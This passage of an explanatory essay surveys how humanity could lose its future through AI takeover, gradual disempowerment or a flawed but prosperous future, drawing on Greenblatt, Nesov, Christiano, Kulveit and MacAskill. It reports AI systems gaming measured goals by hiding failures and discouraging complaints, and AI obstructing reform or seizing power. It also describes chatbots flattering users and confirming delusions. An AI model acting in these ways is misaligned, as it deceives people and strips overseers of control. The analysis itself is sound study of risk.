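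A slight motive to keep humans alive might fail if the AI is so impatient that even a month's delay matters a lot to it. It might also fail if several AI systems are racing to expand. Any system that slowed down for our sake might lose a large share of resources to the others, even though they would all lose almost nothing if they all accepted the same delay. Christiano considers this kind of conflict the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover, but Soares expects one system to win too quickly for long fights over resources. The AI might also never get round to saving us. Greenblatt observes that human organisations are bad at carrying out very small priorities unrelated to their main work.

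Greenblatt thinks deliberate extermination after a takeover is the least likely of the three. An AI might acquire strange preferences about humans because they featured so prominently in its training, but he expects it to settle on more general goals after reflection. He also thinks it might harm people as a threat in bargaining with others, which could be worse for the people harmed than death.

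These numbers are judgements, and Greenblatt describes his notes as low-effort and very speculative. In an earlier comment under Soares's post, he gave a 50% chance that a misaligned takeover would kill more than 99% of people, then lowered it to about a third, and later to 20%. The reader who proposed the example with the stars accepts much of Greenblatt's reasoning but puts the chance that AI would care even a little at no more than 10–15%, compared with Greenblatt's 85%. There is little evidence to settle the difference because nobody has observed a superintelligence.

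### Nesov's forecast of comfort without power

Nesov is more optimistic about survival than Greenblatt. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, he predicts that if companies stay on their present course and soon build general AI, humanity will probably survive and live well but permanently lose its power. His rough odds are 20% for extinction, 2% for a future in which humanity gets a significant part of the reachable universe, and 1% for one that seriously violates what people would want. This leaves about 77% for comfortable disempowerment, which could come about through a violent takeover or through people voluntarily handing over control.

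He expects the surviving humans to be comfortable because mistreatment usually has a purpose. Factory-farmed animals suffer because farmers can produce meat more cheaply that way, and conquered peoples suffered because their conquerors wanted their labour. A superintelligence with mature technology would have no use for humans, so it would gain nothing by making them miserable. Once it had decided to keep them, it could run their world extremely well with little extra matter or energy, the only scarce resources, because skill would be plentiful.

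This scenario depends on Nesov's premise of *minimal alignment*, that the AI cares enough about humanity to preserve it when doing so is safe and takes very few resources. He compares this to how people would probably feel about a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. Most of us wouldn't give the octopuses half of the Earth, but we wouldn't want them to die out. He thinks AI might pick up a similar attitude from the human writing it is trained on, or from partly successful attempts to give it good values.

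The attitude would then have to persist as AI systems built better ones. Nesov suggests that the first general AIs might halt work on superintelligence until they knew how to control it, because an uncontrolled superintelligence would threaten them too. One commenter finds this unlikely and expects any real general AI to want faster progress.

The same commenter calls the arrangement a "very fragile equilibrium", because humans would go extinct if they were worth slightly less to the AI than some other use of the same resources, and would get a real share of power if they were worth slightly more. Nesov answers that preserving humanity would take so few resources that the balance need not be delicate. He concedes that this doesn't help if the AI doesn't care about humans at all, since it would not spend even that small amount on them.

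Another commenter objects that humans have treated weaker groups badly, citing indigenous peoples and the species we have driven to extinction, and asks why AI trained on human writing would behave better. A third replies that people do put some effort into saving endangered species, and that the same fraction of an AI's resources would be enough to preserve humanity. This is a fair answer about resources, but many species died out because nobody who cared had the power to protect them in time. An AI's concern would have to take effect before its factories made Earth uninhabitable.

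Nesov also defines survival broadly. He allows that a superintelligence especially unwilling to spare resources for humans might let everyone die and later restart humanity from genetic records and internet archives. In his terms, humanity's future would have survived, but Greenblatt and most people alive today would count this as extinction.

### How survivors might live

In the more comfortable scenarios, people might keep Earth or live in a simulated world built to suit them. They might have excellent medicine, no need to work, and freedom to run their own affairs. In Bales's terms, they would be disenfranchised but not incapacitated. They could choose their own laws, but they couldn't build a competing AI or control what happened outside the small domain left to them.

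In other scenarios, people would survive but have little of a normal life. Greenblatt points out that an AI with only a slight preference for human survival could put people in a shelter while it destroyed the biosphere. It could also scan their brains and run the copies on a computer, which he thinks might take a thousandth of the resources needed to preserve Earth. Some people would regard that as death, though others would welcome it. Soares considers it plausible that an AI would store our brain-states to sell to aliens, and what happened to us would then depend on the buyers.

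Captivity could also involve forced labour, but probably only for a limited time. An AI in Bales's Goldilocks zone might make people work and watch them closely. If its abilities kept growing, it would eventually stop needing their work or obedience and might leave them alone. They still would not regain power, because by then the AI would control almost everything else.

The disempowerment would probably be harder to reverse than a human dictatorship, since AI rulers would have no succession problem and no foreign rivals. The AIs could also guard people closely. One commenter under Soares's post calculates that several superintelligent guards for every human would use much less energy than that human's body. Nesov imagines that humans might have no direct access to the physical world, which would make them harmless without changing how they think.

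People might still regain some influence if the AI systems came into conflict with one another or their values changed. Either could happen over millions of years, but new AI rulers might be less tolerant of humans than the old ones. Survivors could do little to make a good outcome more likely, and a few might prefer to avoid attention.

### Shriek, flawed realisation or dystopia

In Bostrom's 2002 scheme, a takeover with survivors is normally a *shriek*, and his "flawed superintelligence" scenario is almost exactly this case. The takeover would be a *crunch* only if the AI itself fell short of posthumanity, which is unlikely.

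In the 2013 scheme, an AI takeover that leaves humans alive is a *flawed realisation* if the AI reaches technological maturity but achieves little of value with it, however advanced the humans' own technology is. If the AI stops developing well short of maturity, the outcome is *permanent stagnation*.

Ord's closest category for this outcome is *unrecoverable dystopia*. The dystopia is *enforced* if the AI systems count among its inhabitants. If only humans count, it could be *undesired*, or *desired* if most of them were content. The dystopia label is easy to accept if the survivors live in a shelter under a ruined atmosphere, but philosophers disagree about whether comfortable survivors have suffered an existential catastrophe.

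## Gradual disempowerment without a takeover

Humans could also lose control of civilisation without any AI system trying to seize it. Companies, governments and ordinary people might hand one task after another to AI because it did each one better or more cheaply, until human decisions had little effect on what happened. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that small improvements in AI could bring this about without a sudden leap in ability, and that the result would be an existential catastrophe.

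The argument starts from why economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Another is that these systems need people. A company needs staff and customers, an army needs soldiers, and a religion needs believers, so an institution that treats people badly enough eventually weakens. This dependence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. If AI could replace the staff, soldiers and believers, people's deliberate influence would weaken too, since strikes only work when the employer needs the strikers.

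### Getting what we can measure

Christiano (2019) described an earlier version of the idea in *What failure looks like*. He contrasts goals that are easy to measure, such as reducing reported crime, with similar goals that are hard to measure, such as actually preventing crime. Machine learning tries a huge number of strategies and keeps those that score well, so he expects it to help much more with the easily measured goals.

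Suppose a police force uses AI to reduce complaints and make the public feel safer. At first the best way to do this may be to catch burglars. Later the system may score better by hiding failures and discouraging complaints. Officials notice and add a new measure, and the system finds a way to raise that too. Christiano expects such repairs to work for a while. Eventually the system becomes too complicated for people to repair without more AI, which also pursues something measurable. People may be getting richer throughout, so there might never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

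Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper", but in Bostrom's 2002 scheme it is closer to a shriek. Bostrom's whimpers begin only after a posthuman civilisation has arisen, whereas Christiano's story starts with present-day companies and police forces, and people lose their influence long before they become posthuman. By the time civilisation spreads to the stars, human values are already a minor force in it.

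The second half of Christiano's post describes a takeover scenario, in which AI systems seek influence for themselves. In the first half, developers have still failed to make AI try to do what its users want. Kulveit and colleagues claim that even success at this would not be enough to prevent disempowerment, and their critics mostly dispute that claim.

### The economy

According to figures Kulveit and colleagues cite, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century. Farmers, lorry drivers and baristas help supply a cup of coffee because they want to earn money, and customers have money to spend mainly because they do useful work too. If AI did the work, workers would no longer receive most of the income, and companies would have less reason to make what workers want.

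Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do the rest. A calculator does the arithmetic, but a person still has to decide what to calculate. AI might eventually do both. Companies that insisted on human review of every decision would then be slower than competitors that didn't. Workers might also stop training for jobs they expected AI to take, so human skills could decline before AI was good enough to do those jobs.

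Wages could be a misleading warning sign. In a simplified projection that Kulveit and colleagues include, wages rise at first and then collapse shortly before machines can do everything. The share of income that goes to workers is probably a better measure, since it can fall while wages are still rising. The long-run figures show no such fall, but they come from a period when AI did very little of the work.

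Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In *relative* disempowerment, people stay rich, perhaps through investments or a basic income, but have less and less say in what the economy produces. In *absolute* disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in a world that is wealthy overall.

### Culture

Ideas have always needed people to spread them. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, which limited how harmful a lasting one could be. AI can already write and recommend content, and might one day make up much of the audience. An ideology could then spread even if it did not benefit humans. AI could also test variations of a message far faster than people can, and find the most addictive ones before anyone learned to resist them.

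One small example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users shared its outbursts, journalists wrote about them, and the text entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models. Kulveit and colleagues see this as an early case of a cultural pattern that survives partly because machines reproduce it easily. But Sydney became famous because people found it entertaining, so its spread still depended mostly on human taste.

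ChatGPT alone has more than 800 million weekly users (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026, *Who's in Charge?*). That shows how many people AI could influence, but gives little indication of whether they have lost control of their culture. The milder outcome might resemble the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which Kulveit and colleagues describe as more expressive than ever in some ways but marginal in the countries around them.

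### The state, and a comparison with oil

States need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historian Charles Tilly's argument that this need helped make governments more responsive. As autocracies, South Korea and Taiwan invested in educating their people, and both became democracies about two generations later.

In a hypothetical country with an output of 100 units, 60 go to wages and 40 to profits. The government taxes both at 30%, so it collects 30 units, 18 of them from wages. AI then triples output to 300, but wages fall to 15 and profits rise to 285. At the same tax rate, the government now collects 90 units, three times as much as before, but only 4.5 of them come from wages. The share of its revenue that comes from wages has fallen from 60% to 5%.

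The government also has less financial reason to educate people. Suppose that one unit spent on schools used to raise wages by five units in the long run, which brought in 1.5 units of tax. If the same spending now raises wages by only half a unit, the government gets back 0.15 units, so it no longer profits from good schools, even though it can easily afford them.

Voters might demand a generous basic income, which would protect their standard of living but leave them dependent on a state that hardly depends on them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because fixing the economic problem this way makes people rely on the government staying responsive. The owners of the AI companies would pay nearly all the taxes and could use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion. A similar problem arises if the state tries to protect culture from AI, since a government with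 the power to decide what people may see can also use it to avoid criticism.

Political scientists use the term *rentier states* for countries that live on income such as oil money instead of taxing their people. Saudi Arabia and Qatar fit the argument well, because their citizens pay no personal income tax, receive generous public services and have little say in government. Norway doesn't fit, because it was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Strong institutions can apparently survive a change in where the government's money comes from. Scholars also disagree about how much oil causes autocracy, since many oil states were autocracies before they were rich.

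AI could be worse than oil in one respect, because oil states still need workers. In 1978, strikes by Iranian oil workers helped bring down the Shah. If machines ran the industry and policed the streets, nobody could do that. AI might also draft the laws and advise the people who vote on them. Sharma and colleagues mention that some members of the British House of Commons already appear to use it to write speeches, though this does not mean they have lost control of policy.

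The comparison with oil states has a more serious weakness for Kulveit and colleagues' argument. Power in an oil state stays with royal families and officials, who are human, so oil states are good evidence that most people could lose influence, but not that everyone could.

### Could people get their influence back?

Sienicki and Sienicki say that people are permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have also permanently lost any realistic way to regain it. Someone living under a military government may have almost no influence today, but the government still needs people to run the railways, so the situation can change. Sienicki and Sienicki add that dependence alone need not lead to disempowerment. For example, city dwellers depend completely on farmers, but farmers don't rule them.

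*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes one way disempowerment could become irreversible. Outrage over a few selected issues makes human deliberation look inefficient, so institutions delegate more decisions to AI. People get out of practice at governing and eventually can no longer challenge the AI's decisions. They keep their votes and official positions, but these no longer have much effect. The early steps are plausible, but the claim of irreversibility needs more support, since people can relearn lost skills.

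A stronger reason to expect disempowerment to be permanent is that people would have lost their bargaining power. Suppose most voters decide in 2090 to take back control from AI systems that run farms, hospitals and the army. They couldn't credibly threaten a strike or a revolt. A quick change could cause shortages, and a slow one could leave the country behind its rivals. Christiano expects any country that sharply slows its use of AI to fall behind economically and militarily. He also expects the AI systems to obstruct reform, because each pursues some simple goal, such as profit, that the reform would make harder to achieve.

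These obstacles would probably not all last. Shortages and rivalry might delay reform for generations, but a treaty or greater wealth could remove them. For the loss to be permanent, something would have to keep preventing reform for millions of years. The result would be very like a takeover if AI systems did this in pursuit of their own goals, or a dictatorship if a small human elite did it. Gradual disempowerment may therefore matter more as a route to those two outcomes than as a separate outcome.

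People could also regain political power too late. If AI-run organisations had already claimed most of the reachable universe and used it for something worthless, reviving democracy on Earth would recover very little, and the loss of potential would be permanent.

### From disempowerment to extinction

Kulveit and colleagues argue that disempowerment could plausibly lead to extinction or something similar. People need land, energy and raw materials, and AI systems might outbid them for all three.

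This could happen even while incomes were rising. Suppose a household earns 100 units a year and spends 30 on food, housing and heating. Every decade, its income doubles but the price of these necessities rises fivefold. After ten years it earns 200 and spends 150 on necessities, which leaves it less to spare than before. After twenty years it earns 400, but the necessities cost 750. The household might then be unable to buy enough food, even if it could afford excellent virtual entertainment.

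Governments could respond by reserving some land and energy for people. Keeping humanity alive takes only a small share of the Earth's resources, and people who own land would grow richer as its price rose. The process would end in extinction only if humans were too powerless to protect even that small share and whoever or whatever held power was unwilling to give it to them. Starvation would also be far harder to ignore than a slow loss of influence.

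Kulveit and colleagues nevertheless quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who wrote in 2024 that there was a 50% chance of humanity gradually ceding the Earth to AI in a way that leads to extinction. He placed most of that probability between 2030 and 2040. This is one person's estimate, and the argument for it depends on the same difficult step. Extinction is the least convincing part of the case, but even without it, a permanent loss of influence could destroy most of humanity's potential.

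### Would good advisers prevent it?

Critics often object that people would see the danger coming because AI would warn them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a set of rough notes posted on LessWrong, develops this objection. A few dozen people control the leading AI companies and the governments of the United States and China. If AI is aligned, each of them could ask a truthful and extremely intelligent assistant where current policies are heading, and would have strong selfish reasons to listen. They would also deal with one another repeatedly, which usually makes cooperation easier because anyone who cheats can expect retaliation.

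Kulveit replied in the comments that a government's AI would probably be loyal to the government as an institution, not to the people at the top. He thinks the nominal leader of a large organisation often serves it more than they control it. If an AI served the American state, officials would be left approving decisions they hadn't really made. An AI that served the president personally would turn a republic into a dictatorship, which he expects both the state and the citizens to resist.

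The critic asked why officials wouldn't notice this and change the AI's goals, and why an AI loyal to the state wouldn't protect citizens, as the state is formally supposed to do. An institution's goals come only from its rules and members, so Kulveit needs to explain where the AI would get goals that none of those members share. Competition is the most likely answer. A defence ministry may keep adopting faster weapons that none of its officials want, because they fear that a rival will adopt them first.

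People might also choose bad advisers. In the strongest version of the scenario in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, customers dislike unwelcome truths, so companies sell AI that flatters them, and eventually the companies believe the flattery too. Then nobody has a truthful adviser to ask, even though developers know how to build one. The notes argue in response that AI will have to be truthful wherever people can check it, and that this truthfulness may carry over to other subjects.

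Sharma and colleagues provide some evidence about what users want. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for signs that the AI might distort someone's picture of reality, make moral judgements for them, or take over decisions that should reflect their own values. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and the other two had worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

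Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, a severe risk of distorting reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some of these, Claude emphatically confirmed users' beliefs that intelligence agencies or relatives were secretly persecuting them. In less severe cases involving decisions, it wrote romantic messages that users seemed to send word for word. At 100 million conversations a day, the same rate would produce about 76,000 conversations with a severe risk of distorting reality.

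Moderate or severe risks appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5% of those about health, but in less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use. Actual harm was harder to observe. The researchers found signs that users had acted on distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and against their own values in 0.018%. They consider these figures lower bounds, because people who regret following advice may never return to say so.

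In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk received more positive ratings than average. A company that trains its AI to please users could therefore make it a worse adviser. Conversations with these risks also seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers don't know why, and the mix of people giving ratings may have changed.

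The measurements are also rough. Another Claude model rated the severity of each case, and more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because on a four-level scale a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level for every case except the severe ones.

Sharma and colleagues measure a much narrower kind of disempowerment than the one Kulveit and colleagues fear. They count people as disempowered if their beliefs are false, or if their judgements or actions don't reflect their own values. By that standard, prisoners and well-informed people with no political influence can still count as empowered. The results bear on whether people would choose and use good advisers, and perhaps on culture, but not on whether workers or voters are losing power. Sharma and colleagues suggest that teams of people and AI could link the two kinds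 of disempowerment. If such teams outcompeted people working alone, and their work gradually stopped reflecting the people's values, more and more of the economy would drift away from what humans want.

Good advice can itself carry a cost, as a mathematical model in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) shows. It measures a person's loss as

*D* = *V*(alone) − *V*(with the adviser)

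where each *V* is how well the person can expect to do, judged by the goals they started with. If someone would score 60 alone and 80 with the adviser, *D* is −20, and the adviser has helped. If the adviser brings the score down to 45, *D* is 15. But under the model's assumptions, as the adviser's influence grows, the amount that the person could be sure of achieving through their own choices shrinks, even if their goals never change. A benevolent adviser can more than make up for this, so the person may be better off and still have less control. They are then in trouble if the adviser ever stops being benevolent. This is a result about a model, so it shows that good advice and loss of control can go together, but not how often they do.

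### Would owners and voters keep control?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also disputes the economic argument, and suggests that the result would be a few very rich humans rather than powerless ones. Humans own the companies, so if wages disappeared, the income would go to human shareholders, and AI could invest it for them. Even if AI systems earned wages, people could make more copies of them until competition drove those wages down to the cost of running the computers. Governments could also tax AI income at more than 50% and give the money to people.

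In reply, Kulveit argues that property is only as secure as the state that protects it, so this solution again makes everything depend on the state. He adds that investors may find it hard to hold a share of a rapidly changing economy. *Gradual Disempowerment* cites the English landed aristocracy, who owned much of the country's wealth when the Industrial Revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. Another commenter pointed out in 2025 that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI.

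Legal ownership can also become a formality. Kulveit's example is the British tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Kings once had a real say in what taxes to collect and how to spend them, but today the agency is the king's in name only. Shareholders of an AI-run company might end up in a similar position.

One reader replied that Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I and drove out James II, and that later British kings gave up the rest of their powers partly because they knew what had happened to kings who resisted. That makes the example look more like a violent takeover followed by sensible surrenders. In any case, the power went to other humans. The reader conceded that persuasion also played a part, since some aristocrats were won over by the most brilliant writers of the day, who often criticized monarchy. AI writers could perhaps persuade humans to give up power in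 the same way. But if brilliant writing is easy to produce, the human side could have plenty of it too.

Whether human ownership lasts depends partly on whether companies gain an advantage by removing their human owners. Suppose companies with no human owners begin with 1% of the world's capital and grow by 10% a year, while human-owned companies grow by 7%. The companies without human owners would hold about 14% of the capital after a century and 72% after two. A small advantage would eventually give them most of the world's capital, but people would have many decades to notice it and tax it away. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also questions whether there would be any advantage, because a human owner can let an AI run a company without interference and still collect the profits.

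That answer works only if the AI passes on the profits. The notes describe a world where it doesn't. People there have to use AI systems that devote more than 99% of what they produce to the systems' own aims, because anyone who refuses falls behind even faster. The AI isn't seeking power, but it isn't properly aligned either. The critic finds this version coherent but not very likely.

### A separate danger or part of the others?

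The critic concludes that gradual disempowerment is mainly a useful way of thinking about misaligned AI and the concentration of power. The critic thinks all humans could lose power even if developers had solved alignment, but considers this about ten times less likely than a catastrophe from either of those causes.

One argument for this is that partial alignment may not last. If AI is roughly trustworthy, people could use millions of copies to make it more trustworthy, and they would have years to succeed while the economy slowly changed. If the copies secretly sabotaged the work, that would be the familiar danger of AI that seeks power. Kulveit answers that gradual disempowerment does not require badly misaligned AI. It could happen with AI that does what its developers want and approve of, and that handles conflicts between their wishes reasonably well. The two of them seem to disagree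 mainly about how much control anyone has over large institutions, and less about the AI itself.

The critic also suggests leaving most of the work until later, because a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and to use better AI against it. This is reasonable if people can tell when the problem has begun. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that armed forces might not notice small losses of human control until commanders had already given up their authority. It also says that researchers still lack a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment, even for the military alone.

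Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of the economy that goes to AI, how many major company decisions AI makes, and how complicated laws have become. Tracking these would cost less than most of the remedies, such as heavy taxes on AI or compulsory human oversight, which would put any country that adopted them alone at a disadvantage. It would also help settle the argument about timing.

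### How the three schemes classify it

In Bostrom's 2002 scheme, gradual disempowerment is most likely a *shriek*, because the AI-run civilisation that replaces human rule would probably be a form of posthumanity. The outcome would be a *crunch* if technology levelled off before posthumanity was reached.

In Bostrom's 2013 scheme, gradual disempowerment is a *flawed realisation* if the AI-run economy reaches technological maturity but produces little of value, and *permanent stagnation* if it never reaches maturity. Even if every human died along the way, the outcome could still be a flawed realisation, because Bostrom's definition of humanity may include the machines.

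In Ord's categories, gradual disempowerment would be an *unrecoverable dystopia*, or *extinction* if nobody survived. The dystopia would be *undesired* if competition trapped everyone in a system nobody wanted, and *desired* if people had come to prefer a world that AI ran for them.

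## A prosperous future that achieves little of what was possible

Humanity could lose most of its potential even if it keeps control of AI. Suppose that AI does what people ask, nobody seizes power, and everyone becomes rich. In *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays for Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill argues that such a world would probably still fall far short of what it could have been, and that its inhabitants might never notice.

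*No Easy Eutopia*, the central essay in this argument, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, measures every future against a *best feasible future*, one that humanity would reach if things went exceptionally well. A *eutopia* has at least 90% of that future's value, and a *mostly-great* future has at least half. Extinction has a value of zero.

Moorhouse and MacAskill define these percentages by comparing gambles. A future is worth half as much as the best one if getting it for certain is exactly as good as a coin toss between the best future and extinction. (They add that taking such a gamble on other people's behalf might still be wrong.)

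Moorhouse and MacAskill then describe a "common-sense utopia". A hundred billion people live in and around our solar system, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't hurt others. War has ended, nature has recovered, and animals hardly suffer. Most people would probably put this world well above the halfway mark. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude it could easily fall below that mark, though they concede this isn't intuitively obvious. If they are right, a 60% chance of eutopia with a 40% chance of extinction would be better than the certainty of any one of many futures that sound wonderful.

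A future can be worth a small fraction of the best one and still be very good. The *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns against imagining such futures as barren. Even our own world without any harm or pain might achieve only a tiny fraction of what a great future could.

### How one mistake could cost most of the value

Many past societies did terrible things, such as keeping slaves and subjugating women, because of what people believed rather than because they were poor. Often even the victims didn't see clearly that these things were wrong. People with very different moral views also think something is badly wrong today. Some point to the millions of children who die of easily preventable diseases, others to the more than 70 million abortions a year, and others to the destruction of species. Few of them would expect wealth alone to solve the problem they point to.

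A richer and more capable society would have new ways to go wrong. It might fill the future with "happiness machines" that feel constant bliss but have no friendships, knowledge or freedom. That future could be close to ideal if only experience matters, but it would lose almost all the value it could have had if the other things matter too. A society might also stay in one solar system when it could have filled billions of galaxies with good lives, or ban the most valuable activities because they seem unnatural. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that there is often no safe choice, because what one moral theory recommends can be disastrous according to another.

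They suggest that one mistake could do so much damage because the value of the future may be more like a product than a sum:

*V* = *x*₁ × *x*₂ × … × *x*ₙ

Each *x* is a score between 0 and 1 for something that matters, such as happiness, freedom or diversity. If five factors all score 0.9, the future is worth about 0.59. If one of them drops to 0.1, the future's value falls to about 0.07, even though the average score is still 0.74. For the future to be worth 0.5 with five equal scores, each score must be about 0.87.

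When Moorhouse and MacAskill draw all five scores at random, the average future is worth about 0.03. A future better than three-quarters of the others is worth about 0.034, and one better than 99.9% of them is worth 0.48.

The model shows how a future could do well in most respects and still lose most of its value, but it assumes that value multiplies. A world without music would lose something important, but hardly everything. The model also draws the scores independently, but a society wise enough to get one big question right would probably do better on the rest. If the five scores always rose and fell together, the average value would be about 0.17 instead of 0.03, which is still low.

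### The mistreatment of digital minds

A prosperous society could still go wrong, most clearly in how it treats digital minds, meaning AI systems or other software whose interests matter for their own sake. Nobody knows whether software can have experiences. If it can, digital minds might greatly outnumber people, because they can copy themselves quickly and live in places where humans can't.

The simplest mistake would be to keep treating digital minds as property. This would be a mistake even if their owners weren't cruel. Moorhouse and MacAskill stress that the minds might not suffer at all, but might just live much worse lives than they could have. Owning such a mind might also be wrong even if it enjoys its work, and if switching one off counts as death, an enormous number would die.

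Suppose a world has 10 billion people and 10 trillion digital minds, and each could have a life worth 90 points. All the people have such lives, but the digital minds' lives are worth only 5 points each. The world then achieves less than 6% of its possible value, even though every human lives as well as possible.

Giving digital minds every right that humans have would also be risky. If they could vote, their growing numbers would soon give them control of most of society. This might be fair, but if there is something especially important about human values, it could mean losing almost everything worthwhile.

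Prosperity would not reveal the mistake, because the people who benefited would have no complaints. Governments might count the minds as equipment in official statistics. The owners would profit from believing that the minds were only tools, and might train AI advisers to agree. The minds might not object either, since developers could design them never to complain and even to enjoy their servitude.

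This would remove one of the main ways societies have corrected injustices. Enslaved people escaped, revolted and wrote books about their experiences, and women campaigned for the vote. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare digital minds to chickens, which can't organise a strike. People outside a group can still care about it, and Britain passed a law against cruelty to cattle in 1822. But factory farming began later, and by 2025 it was killing more than 70 billion land animals a year. The law may have improved the lives of some animals, but it didn't stop a richer society from mistreating far more of them.

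Early mistakes could be hard to undo. The first laws on digital minds might apply to most of the minds that ever exist. MacAskill suggests that moral progress may depend partly on new generations who don't fully share their parents' views. If people could choose the values of their children and their machines, they might pass on their own prejudices intact. They might also alter their own minds so they could never doubt a favourite belief. And AI could enforce an early constitution indefinitely, much as it could keep a dictator in power.

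Without something like this, the mistake would probably not be permanent, because a free society would have millions of years for somebody to notice it and persuade the others.

### Surviving and flourishing

To compare this kind of shortfall with the danger of extinction or takeover, MacAskill and Trammell (2025), in *The basic case for better futures*, use a simple model:

expected value of the future = *S* × *F*

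*S* (Surviving) is the probability that humanity avoids a near-total loss of value this century. *F* (Flourishing) is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids that loss, as a share of the value of the best feasible future.

MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, illustrates this with an *S* of 80% and an *F* of 10%, which he says are close to his own views. The expected value is 8% of the best feasible future. Making survival certain would raise it to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Raising *F* from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as making survival certain.

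The ratio between the two gains is

[*S* / (1 − *S*)] × [(1 − *F*) / *F*]

which is 4 × 9 = 36 in this case. With an *S* of 95% and an *F* of 5%, it is 361. The ratio is above 1 whenever *S* is higher than *F*. Someone who thinks that humanity has a 10% chance of surviving, but that survivors would achieve half of what was possible, gets a ratio of one-ninth and should see survival as the bigger problem. Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* accordingly tells readers with a very high p(doom) that the argument doesn't work for them.

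The same summary cites two forecasts of the risk of extinction this century, about 4% from the forecasting site Metaculus and 1% from superforecasters. Those forecasts cover only part of what *S* measures, because Surviving also requires humanity to avoid being permanently disempowered by AI that creates nothing of value. Ord's 16% estimate for all existential risk this century is a closer match.

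An *F* of 10% could mean that every surviving future is worth a tenth of the best one, or that one in ten is nearly perfect and the rest are almost worthless. The two cases are equivalent in the model, but in the second, most surviving futures would achieve almost nothing of what was possible.

The figure of 36 compares the sizes of the two problems without accounting for how much anyone can do about them. Nobody could make every surviving future perfect, so it is fairer to compare small improvements. On the same figures, one extra percentage point of *F* is worth eight times as much as one extra point of *S*. Working on flourishing is therefore better only if an extra point of *F* takes less than eight times as much effort as an extra point of *S*.

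### Would people find their way to something better?

People may be able to hit a narrow target if they aim for it. Very few ways of arranging metal produce something that flies, but aeroplanes are common because engineers try to build them. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore ask whether people would aim for the best futures.

One hope is that most people would come to agree on what is good and want to bring it about. AI advisers could correct factual mistakes and bad reasoning, which cause many of today's moral disagreements. People also seem to agree on a great deal already, such as the value of health and wealth.

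Moorhouse and MacAskill think this agreement is shallower than it looks, because health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who believes pleasure is all that matters and someone who believes in satisfying people's wishes can both support a new hospital. But once technology can produce either pure bliss or perfectly satisfied wishes, the two will want very different worlds. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to people who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions. After ten metres they are still close, but after a hundred miles they may be very far apart.

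They also doubt that better reasoning would lead everyone to the same moral views. If there are objective moral truths, most people might find them so strange that they would refuse to act on them, or would rather not learn them. If there are none, there is little reason to expect people with different starting points to agree on every important detail.

Great wealth might make people more generous, since a person who already has everything they want loses little by giving. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that the world's billionaires could earn about $800 billion a year from their fortunes, and that they give away about $50 billion, or 6% of that. This is weak evidence that billionaires are ungenerous, because they reinvest most of their income, and their giving may be 20–50% of what they spend. But people with vast wealth could also find new selfish uses for it, such as making thousands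 of copies of themselves.

The more promising possibility is that only some people want what is best, and they bargain with everyone else. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia, while a minority wants as many happy lives as possible. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes the other 20 billion or so galaxies within reach, both groups get nearly everything they want. Similarly, people who care about digital minds could pay the owners to treat them better. If good treatment were cheap, even a small minority might achieve a lot.

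Bargaining works less well between groups that want the same resources for different purposes. If two groups each want every galaxy filled with their own favourite kind of life, neither has much to offer the other. A minority also needs something to bargain with, which it won't have if a few other people hold all the power. And a majority could outlaw what the minority values.

Moorhouse and MacAskill worry most about threats. Someone who cares nothing for digital minds could threaten to torture them unless those who do care hand over their resources. Suppose people spend 1% of all resources on carrying out such threats and 99% on good things. The future still achieves 98% of its possible value if bad things count as much as good ones, but it is worse than extinction if they count a hundred times as much.

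MacAskill once estimated the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1% of what it could be. He later raised the figure to between 5% and 10% because of these arguments, particularly those about bargaining. The new estimate is a judgement rather than a calculation, and the 10% in his illustration is based on it.

### If more resources add less and less value

This argument may seem to depend on an exaggerated idea of how good the future could be. Someone could reasonably think that once a hundred billion people have wonderful lives, filling another galaxy with such lives would add very little value. On that view, a common-sense utopia would already be close to the best possible future.

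Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that most versions of this view still make a mostly-great future hard to reach. In one version, there is a limit to how good the whole universe can be. But the universe is probably enormous and may contain many other civilisations, so ours can change its total value only slightly. For such small changes, the value added is almost proportional to what our civilisation contributes, so doubling that contribution would nearly double the value it adds.

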